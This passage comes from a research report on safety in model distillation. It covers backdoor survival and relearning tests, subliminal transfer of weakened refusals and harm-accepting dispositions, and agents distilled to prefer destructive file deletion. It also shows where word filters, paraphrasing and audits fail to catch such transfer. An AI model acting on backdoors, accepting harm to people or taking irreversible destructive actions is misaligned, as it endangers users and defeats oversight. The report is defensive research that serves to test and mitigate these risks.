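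2. Fine-tune the model on a few triggered examples of the bad behaviour, and do the same with a control model that never had the backdoor. Count how many examples each needs to reach a given attack success rate.

The second version needs a control because triggered examples can teach a backdoor to any model. Suppose the cleaned model reaches 80% after 10 examples. If the control needs 60, the removal left much of the backdoor in the weights. If the control also needs about 10, we can't tell from the result whether any of the old backdoor remains. The control should have the same size and similar training, and the test should use several learning rates for both models, since a single badly chosen rate could make relearning look harder than it is.

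All of this requires a known trigger. A developer without one can still test the method by planting a backdoor in a copy of the teacher, running the same removal and checking whether the backdoor survives. Testing both a rare trigger and a composite one is worthwhile because clean distillation had such different effects on them. Removing the planted backdoors makes the method more credible, but the attacker may have used a kind of backdoor that the developer didn't think to plant.

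## Checking whether harmless task data carried the teacher's safety dispositions

A backdoor affects only prompts that contain its trigger, but a teacher can also be less safe in general, for instance because someone weakened its refusals or because it readily accepts harm to people to get a task done. In several experiments from 2026, training on such a teacher's answers to harmless questions made students less safe, even though checks found nothing unsafe in the answers. In other experiments, it had little or no effect. The outcome seems to depend on how closely the teacher and student are related, how the developer trains the student and which kind of safety the test measures.

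### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues described this kind of transfer in 2025 as *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that prefers owls and passes this preference on to other models. The training data were sequences of numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that contained anything else. Cloud told Hasson of *Scientific American* that even the model that wrote the numbers can't pick out the ones linked to a trait better than chance.

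The effect is reliable mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that requires this condition, according to their summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. A simplified calculation shows why shared weights matter. Let both models start from weights $\theta$, and let the teacher's training move it to $\theta+\delta$, where $\delta$ is small. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

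$$\Delta=\eta J^{\top}J\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\|J\delta\|^2\ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from unrelated weights, $\delta$ isn't small and the approximation fails. Even with shared weights, the calculation doesn't guarantee that any particular behaviour will transfer.

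Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Their student learned to recognise digits without training on any images of digits or any of the teacher's scores for the digit labels. Hinton and colleagues trained a student without images of threes, but that student still had the teacher's scores for "3" on images of other digits.

### A teacher with weakened refusals

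*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a student's refusals weaken when its teacher's do. The researchers calculated the difference between a model's average hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts, which gives a direction associated with refusal. Subtracting a multiple of this direction from the teacher's hidden states while it writes makes it refuse less, without changing its weights.

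The teachers were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each answered the same 1,000 harmless prompts with and without this steering, and the researchers dropped prompts where either answer was garbled. For each steering strength, they trained a student from the same chat model on the steered teacher's answers. They also trained a control student on the unsteered answers. They then gave all the models 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses.

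If $u$ is the unsafe-response rate, the transfer ratio is

$$\tau=\frac{u_{\text{student}}-u_{\text{control student}}}{u_{\text{steered teacher}}-u_{\text{unsteered teacher}}}$$

A ratio of 0 means none of the teacher's change reached the student, and 1 means the student changed as much as the teacher. The table gives unsafe-response rates in percent.

| Steering strength | Llama 2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama 2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
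|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

At the strongest setting, for example, the Qwen ratio is $(60-6)/(92-4)=0.61$. The table omits a strength of 0.05 because the teachers barely changed at that setting, so the ratio means little.

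The unsteered teacher is also the student's starting checkpoint, so the first row shows the effect of fine-tuning on harmless answers alone. This fine-tuning raised the unsafe-response rate by one or two points, while training on the steered Qwen teacher's answers raised it by up to 56 points.

König and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 has a sharp threshold below which its students stay safe. The data give this some support. If a quarter of the teacher's change had reached the Llama student at a strength of 0.15, the student would have given about 13 unsafe responses, and the chance of five or fewer would be about 1%. But they trained only one student per setting, so they can't rule out variation between training runs. The 0.32 for Llama is also less reliable than the 0.25, because 19% of the teacher's outputs at the strongest setting were degenerate.

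The researchers didn't steer a teacher in a random direction, a control they acknowledge is necessary to tie the effect to refusal. The students may also have learned from visible differences in the text. A cautious chat model sometimes adds warnings to harmless answers or refuses harmless requests, and a steered one may do so less often. If so, a developer could find the signal by comparing the two models' answers.

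### Correct answers to science questions

All the students in that experiment started from the same model as their teacher. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested whether a disposition can pass between different models through correct answers to ordinary questions.

The experiment used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, both trained on 22 short first-person scenarios that end in a decision. One version learned to choose the option that accepts harm, and the other learned to choose the option that avoids it. Both were tested on ManagerBench, where a model must choose between advancing its assigned goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model takes the safer option. The benchmark also includes control scenarios where only property is at risk, to detect models that have just become overcautious.

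The harm-accepting, harm-avoiding and unmodified teachers then answered questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Of the initial 16,364 questions, Tang and Yen kept only those that all three teachers could answer correctly, along with one correct answer from each teacher. The three training sets therefore have the same questions, and none contains harmful requests or refusals. The table shows the percentage of harm avoidance for the teachers and two of the students, one from Alibaba and one from IBM.

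| Model | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (the teacher itself) | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The difference between the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding columns is 31.4 points for the teachers, 27.7 for the Qwen students and 23.5 for the Granite students. A third student, Ministral-8B, showed the same order. All these students also improved on the kind of question they trained on, so a developer who looked only at task scores would be satisfied with any of the teachers.

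The middle column is a control for distillation on this material. Compared with that control, the harm-avoiding teacher raised harm avoidance by 13.2 points in the Qwen student and 6.9 in the Granite student, although the teacher had gained only 5.7. By the definition above, the transfer ratios would be 2.3 and 1.2. Because both exceed 1, a transfer ratio is useful for comparing conditions but doesn't measure the share of a trait that passed to the student.

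Refusal tests showed no such pattern. On HarmBench, the Qwen student gave unsafe responses to 20.5% of harmful requests when distilled from the harm-accepting teacher and 21.0% when distilled from the unmodified one. For Granite, the rates were 7.0% and 9.0%. Both students also did slightly better on SORRY-Bench with the harm-accepting teacher. On both tests, the ranking of the teachers varied from student to student.

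The three teachers refused about equally often, so the students had little difference in refusal to inherit. The teachers' unsafe-response rates on HarmBench were 5.5% for the harm-accepting version, 4.5% for the unmodified one and 5.0% for the harm-avoiding one, and none of the differences was significant. The lack of a shift therefore doesn't mean that refusal can't pass this way. A developer who tested both teacher and student for refusal would find nothing wrong with either.

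The disposition also affected some tool choices. PropensityBench puts a model under growing pressure while the permitted way to do a task keeps failing, and offers a harmful tool as an alternative. When the tool had an openly harmful name, students of the harm-accepting teacher chose it more often than students of the harm-avoiding one. The results were less consistent when the tool's name sounded harmless, and the Qwen students differed greatly in how often they used any tool.

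Transfer was much weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the main experiment with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher. Ministral-8B students kept the expected order but with smaller differences, and Granite students hardly differed. Harm avoidance in the two Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points, almost as much as in the Qwen teachers, so the slightly smaller difference between teachers can't fully explain the weaker transfer.

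### The words on which the teachers differ

To find the source of the difference, Tang and Yen looked for *divergence tokens*, an idea from earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues on number sequences. At each position in an answer, they gave both modified teachers the same preceding text and recorded each one's most probable next token. The token in the answer is a divergence token if it was the most probable one for the teacher that wrote the answer but not for the other teacher.

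Only about 2% of positions met this definition. Many were ordinary words, such as "rather" and "how" in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and "hold" and "outcome" in the harm-avoiding teacher's. Whether a word was a divergence token also depended on its context. In the harm-accepting teacher's answers, "how" was one in 35% of its occurrences, so a list of suspicious words would be a poor filter.

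They then trained new students with these positions left out of the loss, and other students with the same number of randomly chosen positions left out. The figures are harm avoidance percentages.

| Student and positions left out | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 31.0 | 58.1 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, divergence tokens | 31.7 | 51.3 | 19.6 |
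| Granite-4.1-8B, none | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, random | 27.5 | 53.6 | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, divergence tokens | 36.8 | 46.3 | 9.5 |

Leaving out the divergence tokens closed 28% of the gap for Qwen and 64% for Granite, compared with leaving out tokens at random. Accuracy on new questions didn't change significantly. The same step had largely stopped the transfer in Schrodi and colleagues' number sequences, so ordinary answers must also contain other clues.

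The method looks less promising as a defence than the shrinking gap suggests. A developer would worry about the harm-accepting teacher, but for Qwen that teacher's student hardly improved, from 31.0% to 31.7%. Nearly all of the narrowing came from the harm-avoiding teacher's student. The method also needs a second teacher for comparison, such as a trusted earlier version of the same model.

Paraphrasing the answers with another model doesn't require a second teacher, but it didn't remove the effect either. Tang and Yen had each of the three student models paraphrase the answers before training, then trained all three on each version. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than the student of the harm-accepting one. For Granite students, the gap was 22.2 points with Qwen's paraphrases, 14.7 with Ministral's and 7.3 with Granite's own.

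The paraphrasing model also influenced the students. Qwen students trained on Ministral's paraphrases avoided harm less often than the untrained Qwen model, by 10 to 27 points, whichever teacher had written the original answers. A developer who paraphrases data to remove one model's influence may therefore introduce the influence of the paraphrasing model.

### Text, logits and on-policy scores

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared the three training signals using one set of teachers. They made each teacher by fine-tuning a chat model on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, then used it to train a fresh copy of the original model. The distillation prompts were harmless requests for advice, tutoring, criticism and summaries on many subjects. When the teacher wrote the answers, a language model filtered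 out misaligned ones. In a second condition, the prompts were maths problems.

A judge model then scored the students' answers to new prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers that were coherent but misaligned, meaning markedly unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful. The starting checkpoint, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave such answers 6.7% of the time, and the misaligned teachers gave them 83.3% of the time.

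| Training signal | Everyday prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence distillation | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Logit distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |

(Another table in the paper gives 28.0% for logit distillation on maths.)

With everyday prompts, training on the teacher's scores transferred more misalignment than training on filtered text. In on-policy distillation, deleting the student's misaligned responses before each update did not change the final misalignment rate. Fu and colleagues found a similar result with a backdoor.

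Maths problems reduced the transfer with all three signals, although this condition used more than six times as many examples per pass. They didn't block it, since an average of 21.8% of the student's answers were misaligned even when a misaligned teacher only supplied probabilities for human-written solutions. Inspecting those solutions couldn't have revealed the teacher's misalignment, because the teacher hadn't written any of them.

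A student's misalignment seems to depend more on which teacher supplies the probabilities than on which model writes the text. One Qwen3-14B teacher had trained on harmful medical tutoring and another on harmful sports summaries. Students trained on the medical teacher's probabilities gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when that teacher had also written the text and 51.7% when the sports teacher had written it. With the sports teacher's probabilities, the rates were 16.4% on the sports teacher's text and 12.8% on the medical teacher's. Replacing an untrusted teacher's text with cleaner text is therefore a weak precaution if the developer still trains the student on that teacher's probabilities.

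Tang and Yen also found on-policy transfer between different models, but it was smaller than in their experiments with text. The students wrote answers to 6,943 questions, and one of the Qwen3-32B teachers scored them. Harm avoidance differed between students trained with the harm-accepting teacher and those trained with the harm-avoiding teacher, by 7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite. These experiments differ from Askin and colleagues' in the questions and the relationship between the models as well as the signal, so the results don't establish which signal is riskiest in general.

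Alignment also transfers this way. Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to train students they had already made misaligned, using the everyday prompts. All three signals restored alignment almost to the original model's level. Aligned teachers also helped when the data were maths problems, though the speed of recovery varied.

However, unrelated data from an aligned teacher might not teach a base model to refuse requests. These students were safety-trained chat models that a short round of fine-tuning had made misaligned. Askin and colleagues suggest that the extensive training before that fine-tuning is why recovery was more complete than the original transfer of misalignment. Li, Zuo and colleagues saw a similar effect in mathematical skill when distillation returned a student to its level before reinforcement learning.

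### An agent that prefers to delete

A language model acting as an agent chooses actions, such as calling a tool to archive or delete a file. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks such as reading files or producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "clean", and trained the student on the rest.

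The first test gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could either delete something or take a reversible action. In a second test, the student could look up information before acting, and its actions took effect. One control teacher had trained on random harmless tasks, and the other on the original 150 tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. The figures are percentages.

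| Model | Chose destruction first, single reply | Chose destruction first, several turns | Ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of deletion teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The controls matter most in the single-reply test. Even the random-task teacher raised the student's rate of destructive choices from 1.2% to 16.4%, because the student learned from its short plans to commit to an action immediately. This effect almost disappeared when the agent could investigate first. The deletion teacher's student was still 20 points more likely than the reversible-action control to choose a destructive action first.

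Results varied widely between training runs, which the average doesn't show. In the single-reply test, three students of the deletion teacher chose destruction first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. If we treat each run as one observation, the standard error of their average is about 15 percentage points. A developer who trains one student could easily get one that is severely affected or one that looks almost normal.

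Evidence for transfer to another model family is weaker. Qwen2.5-7B students averaged 25.5% with a Llama teacher, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model, and one of the three runs fell to 3.6%. When a prompt explicitly forbade destruction, the students usually chose it in at most 3% of trials.

A language-model auditor found only one unsafe plan among 1,200 that had passed the word filter, and removing it didn't reduce the average transfer. Dang and colleagues suggest that the filtering itself may have given the student information. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the surviving plans covered an unusual selection of tasks, which checking each plan separately wouldn't reveal. This selection can't fully explain the transfer, because it persisted in larger models where the filter kept most of the data.

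Another teacher learned a preference for destruction that appeared only after a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit it. A backdoor may transfer to students less easily than a broad trait because it changes the teacher's output on fewer inputs, but this teacher had also learned its preference less strongly, which could explain the result.

### Why the transfer sometimes fails

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for the original number experiments. They compared a model's hidden states with and without an instruction to love cats, and averaged the difference over many prompts:

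$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait instruction},x)-h(\text{neutral instruction},x)\big]$$

Adding this vector to the model's hidden states had much the same effect as the instruction. Fine-tuning shifted the student's hidden states in a similar direction. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Undoing the corresponding shift in the student after fine-tuning removed more than half the trait.

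Their explanation also predicts which traits fail to pass. Across 16 animals, the preferences that students acquired were generally those the vector could produce in the original model. The explanation fits the refusal experiment of König and colleagues especially well, since the teachers in that experiment had a vector added to their hidden states.

In three model families, Blank and colleagues found that preferences transferred only when they trained the student with LoRA, not when they trained all its weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and showed that the effect depends on LoRA's rank, which controls how flexible the added weights are. A Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, it named them in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at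 rank 256.

All four safety experiments described above also trained their students with LoRA or a close variant, so it is unknown whether these dispositions would pass to a student if a developer trained every weight. Full training doesn't prevent every kind of inheritance, because De Muri and colleagues' composite backdoors transferred to fully trained students.

A tester could also miss an inherited trait by using a different system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation, from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues trained the rank-32 wolf student with Qwen's standard system prompt. When they removed this prompt for the test, the rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, it was 19.9%. They studied preferences, so safety dispositions may be less sensitive to the prompt.

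Blank and colleagues also found that a vector from one model did little to help predict another model's numbers, which may be why number sequences rarely transfer traits across model families. The cross-family transfer that Tang and Yen found doesn't necessarily contradict this, because their data were explanations in ordinary language, and word choices may give clues that any language model can learn from. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025), normal-looking text also transferred positive feelings about subjects such as New York City and Ronald Reagan across families, with some caveats.

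CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher to improve OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models at finance. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the teacher refused politically sensitive questions or slanted its answers in China's favour. In July 2026, CTGT reported a negative result in a post titled *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*.

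CTGT's test paired sensitive questions with similar neutral ones and compared how fully a model answered them. According to Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, the teacher scored 45.5 points worse on the sensitive questions. The larger student's gap was 0.4 points before distillation and −1.4 afterwards, so no censorship had appeared. But the teacher gave only short hints where the student's reasoning had gone wrong, the student wrote the rest, and the training set had fewer than 400 examples. The result is reassuring for this kind of narrow correction between unrelated models, but it is weak evidence about training on a teacher's full answers. CTGT also didn't test refusal of harmful requests.

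### Testing a student for an inherited disposition

As with other inherited behaviours, the test requires a control student trained on answers from a trusted teacher, ideally an earlier version of the suspect teacher. Answers from people or an unrelated model can be used instead, but the comparison is less precise because those answers also differ in style from the suspect teacher's.

Evaluators should test both students on harmful requests, decisions that trade a goal against harm to people, and ambiguous tasks with an irreversible option. They should run these tests with both the system prompt from training and the one planned for use. Each condition needs several training runs because a small change in the training data can have a large effect. When Dang and colleagues deleted a single plan from one student's training data, its rate of destructive choices rose from 8.8% to 27.8%.

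### Reducing the transfer during and after distillation

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to prevent unwanted traits by keeping the student close to its starting checkpoint early in training. Their loss is

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda(t)\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{start}}\,\|\,p)$$

where $p_{\text{start}}$ is the starting checkpoint's distribution and $p$ the student's. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero.

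Yanagisawa and colleagues tested a penalty that pulls the student towards its old behaviour, using mathematical reasoning written by teachers with a favourite animal. Averaged over five student models, the probability of naming that animal rose by 0.9 points with the penalty and 3.3 without it. Maths scores rose by 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it, although Llama-3-8B's gain was 7.3 points smaller with the penalty. Applying the penalty late worked less well, as did paraphrasing the data. The study covered only favourite animals and the language of responses, so the method still needs testing on safety dispositions. It also helps only if the starting checkpoint was safe.

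Tang and Yen tried to repair their students after distillation, using either supervised fine-tuning on safety data or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. One version of DPO used general safety pairs, and another used pairs modelled on ManagerBench. The table gives harm avoidance in percent.

| Student and teacher | No repair | Supervised fine-tuning | General DPO | ManagerBench-style DPO |
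|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified teacher | 45.6 | 3.1 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting teacher | 31.0 | 3.5 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, unmodified teacher | 44.7 | 7.6 | 72.5 | 62.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, harm-accepting teacher | 28.1 | 4.1 | 65.5 | 55.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning made all four students much less safe, raising their unsafe-response rates on HarmBench to between 60% and 65%. The choice of safety examples evidently matters, since a thousand carefully filtered ones had restored the R1 students' safety in STAR-1.

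General DPO raised harm avoidance in every student, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less than the others. The difference shrank from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. After DPO, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher gave unsafe responses to only 4% of HarmBench requests, down from 20.5%, but it still accepted harm in about 61% of the ManagerBench scenarios.

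Whether such a repair is good enough depends on the developer's standard. After the repair, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm more often than the unrepaired student of the unmodified teacher (65.5% against 44.7%), but the corresponding Qwen student still avoided it less often (39.3% against 45.6%). The Granite repair also had a drawback, as the student became more hesitant when only property was at risk, going ahead in 75% of those scenarios instead of 93%.

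## What can be claimed about a distilled model

The developer of a distilled model may want to claim that it refuses harmful requests as reliably as its teacher does, that a known backdoor is gone, that it has no unknown backdoor, or that the teacher's safety evaluation also covers it. Tests can provide good evidence for the first two claims, but much weaker evidence that there is no unknown backdoor, because testers can't deliberately include a trigger they don't know. Whether the teacher's evaluation also covers the distilled model depends on what that evaluation measured.

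### The student refuses as well as its teacher

To support the claim that a distilled model refuses harmful requests as well as its teacher, a developer gives both models the same harmful requests. The developer also tests the student's starting checkpoint on them to see what distillation changed. The claim needs a margin, which is the largest increase in unsafe responses over the teacher's rate that the developer would accept. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because small tests often miss real differences.

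Let $n$ be the number of requests. Let $b$ be the number on which only the comparison model responded safely, and $c$ the number on which only the student did. The rise in the student's unsafe-response rate, with its 95% interval, is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The claim has support if the top of this interval is below the margin. Here are invented results for one student on 1,000 harmful requests:

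| Student compared with | Both safe | Only comparison model safe | Only student safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 865 | 45 | 35 | 55 |
| Starting checkpoint | 880 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The student gave 100 unsafe responses, the teacher 90 and the starting checkpoint 60. The student's unsafe response rate is 1.0 point higher than the teacher's, with an interval from −0.8 to 2.8. A developer who had set a margin of 3 points before the test could claim that the student refuses as well as its teacher. Readers also need the comparison with the starting checkpoint, which shows that distillation made the student refuse less often. Its unsafe response rate rose by 4.0 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 5.7.

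With only 100 requests and the same proportions, the interval for the second comparison would run from −1.5 to 9.5 points. The developer could truthfully report no statistically significant loss, but the data would be consistent with a loss of 9 points.

A student can easily match its teacher's refusal rate when the teacher refuses little. On the MITRE cyberattack test, the 70B student of R1 gave safe responses more often than the released R1 but still failed on more than three quarters of the requests. A claim that a student matches its teacher should therefore always include the student's own unsafe-response rate and the languages, system prompt and kinds of request tested. The claim also covers only refusal. Tang and Yen's students had similar refusal rates but differed greatly in how readily they accepted harm to people.

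### A known backdoor is gone

A developer who knows the trigger can insert it into many requests and count how often the planted behaviour appears. If the trigger works on a share $p$ of requests, the chance of seeing no activation in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the behaviour never appears in 300 tests, the developer can say with 95% confidence that this trigger works on less than about 1% of such requests. Lowering this limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests, also without the behaviour appearing. The stricter limit may be worth the extra tests, because an attacker who can try 100 times at a success rate of 1% has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

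The bound holds only for the conditions of the test. If the developer puts the trigger at the start of 100 requests, in the middle of another 100 and at the end of the last 100, the bound for each position is 3%, not 1%. Position matters because a student may respond to its trigger only when it comes at the end of a request, as the Gemma students in *Inherited or Learned?* mostly did.

The tests must also be independent, and responses to the same instruction tend to agree. Sumit and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 120 instructions, or 960 responses per version of the test. If none of the 960 had shown the behaviour, the safer calculation would count each instruction as one test. With 120 tests, the formula gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the share of instructions that set off the backdoor at least once in eight tries. Using all 960 responses would give a bound of 0.3%, but only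 by treating them as independent.

When the planted behaviour is answering harmful requests, the count will rarely be zero, since most models sometimes answer them anyway, so the developer has to compare rates with and without the trigger. In De Muri and colleagues' experiments, the rare-word backdoor from human-feedback training is the clearest case of one that vanished. The student answered 2.0% of 300 harmful requests with the trigger and 1.3% without it. If we treat the two sets as separate samples, the difference is 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 2.7, so the backdoor could still be raising the rate by almost 3 points.

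All these figures describe how the student behaves now. A claim that the backdoor won't return after further training needs a relearning test too.

### No unknown backdoor is present

Testing one trigger 300 times provides no evidence about other triggers, and testing random strings doesn't solve this problem. If the trigger is a single token from a vocabulary of 150,000, a developer who tries 300 different tokens has a 0.2% chance of including the right one. Trying all 150,000 would be feasible, but a composite trigger makes the search far larger. There are about 21 billion ways to choose three words from the 5,000 most common. At a thousand tests per second, trying each combination once would take eight months, and a single try could miss a trigger that works only some of the time or in one position.

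General benchmarks don't help either. Sumit and colleagues report that their Gemma students scored the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, whether or not their training prompts had contained the trigger.

Testing with random strings can sometimes expose a backdoor, because many backdoors also respond to strings that resemble the trigger. The Llama students in the same paper had one of the most selective backdoors, with a two-letter trigger at the end of the request. They still refused 5.8% of requests that ended in a different two-letter string, compared with 0.1% of unchanged requests. But a tester would have to try the right kind of string in the right place and recognise the behaviour as abnormal. This method is unlikely to find a composite trigger, which contains no odd strings.

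The claim that a student has no backdoor has to rest mainly on where each part of the student came from. A backdoor can enter through the starting checkpoint, the teacher or the training data. A developer with good reason to trust all three can justify the claim, though only as strongly as that trust. If one of them is untrusted, the developer can't support the claim but can still report what their search for backdoors covered, for example that they planted a rare trigger and a composite trigger in copies of the teacher and neither reached the student.

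### The teacher's safety evaluation covers the student

Safety evaluations measure both what a model can do and what it tends to do. Some findings about ability may carry over from teacher to student. If a teacher can't help design a weapon, a smaller student trained on its answers probably can't either, unless the student gets the ability from its starting checkpoint or other training data.

The experiments with the R1 students showed that findings about refusal don't carry over in this way. Li, Zhen and colleagues tested 32 models and found no general relation between size and safety. Larger Gemma models tended to be safer, while larger models in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and R1-distilled families tended to be less safe.

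The closest official rule comes from the EU. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It expects a full assessment of large-scale risks, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks, before a model goes on the market. A developer can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Such a model doesn't need independent external evaluation, for instance. It must meet three conditions for each risk:

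1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in features such as capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

The rule doesn't mention distillation, so a developer has to work out how it applies. A small student will often meet the second condition because it is less capable than its teacher, but that doesn't mean it behaves more safely. In *Inherited or Learned?*, the Llama teachers trained with the trigger at the end scored 57% on MMLU and their students scored 44%, yet the students refused 97% of triggered requests.

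The third condition is harder to meet, because distillation can weaken refusals. It covers only differences that the developer knows about, but the code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement errors. Published results already give developers reason to expect weaker refusals. The sensible reading is that they should measure the student's refusals before relying on the rule, rather than meet the condition by leaving the student untested.

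*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the rule with three sizes of Anthropic's Claude. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safety measures to the other two, most of the evaluation effort can go into the largest. Because the developer applies safety measures to the smaller models too, the example doesn't assume that these measures survive distillation.

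The code also limits which teachers can serve as the reference model. The teacher must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, and there must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The student's developer must also know enough about the teacher. Under the code, this requirement counts as met if the developer built the teacher or has all the information needed to assess it, including its weights. A developer that only has paid API access to a competitor's model would probably not qualify.

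A derived model gets no special treatment, because the three conditions apply to any pair of models. In its *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, welcomed a measure to avoid repeating work on "derived models".

Most distilled models fall outside these rules. The experts who led the drafting say on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the obligations. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer need not count the computation used to train a teacher, but must count the computation used to train the student's starting weights and to generate any training text that isn't public.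 A student can therefore be well below the threshold even if its teacher is far above it.

Developers in the United States or Britain should check separately for guidance from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST) and the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Students made without the teacher's developer

In February 2026, two organisations warned about student models distilled from commercial models without permission. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) distinguishes authorised distillation, within a company or under a permissive licence, from "adversarial" distillation, which breaks the developer's terms and often involves covert access. It warns that models distilled for advanced coding keep the skill but learn "little, if any, of the safety training of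 their source models". The brief doesn't report testing any such model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) appeared the same day. It accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
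| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic writes that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, but its statement includes no safety tests of any of these models. Its evidence concerns who was behind the accounts and what they asked for. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It noticed the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

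The warning is still plausible. Prompts about coding and tool use draw few refusals, so a student trained on the answers gets little chance to learn when to refuse. The student also can't inherit filters that a company runs outside its model. Even a student that sees thousands of refusals may not learn them well, as the experiment with o1-mini showed.

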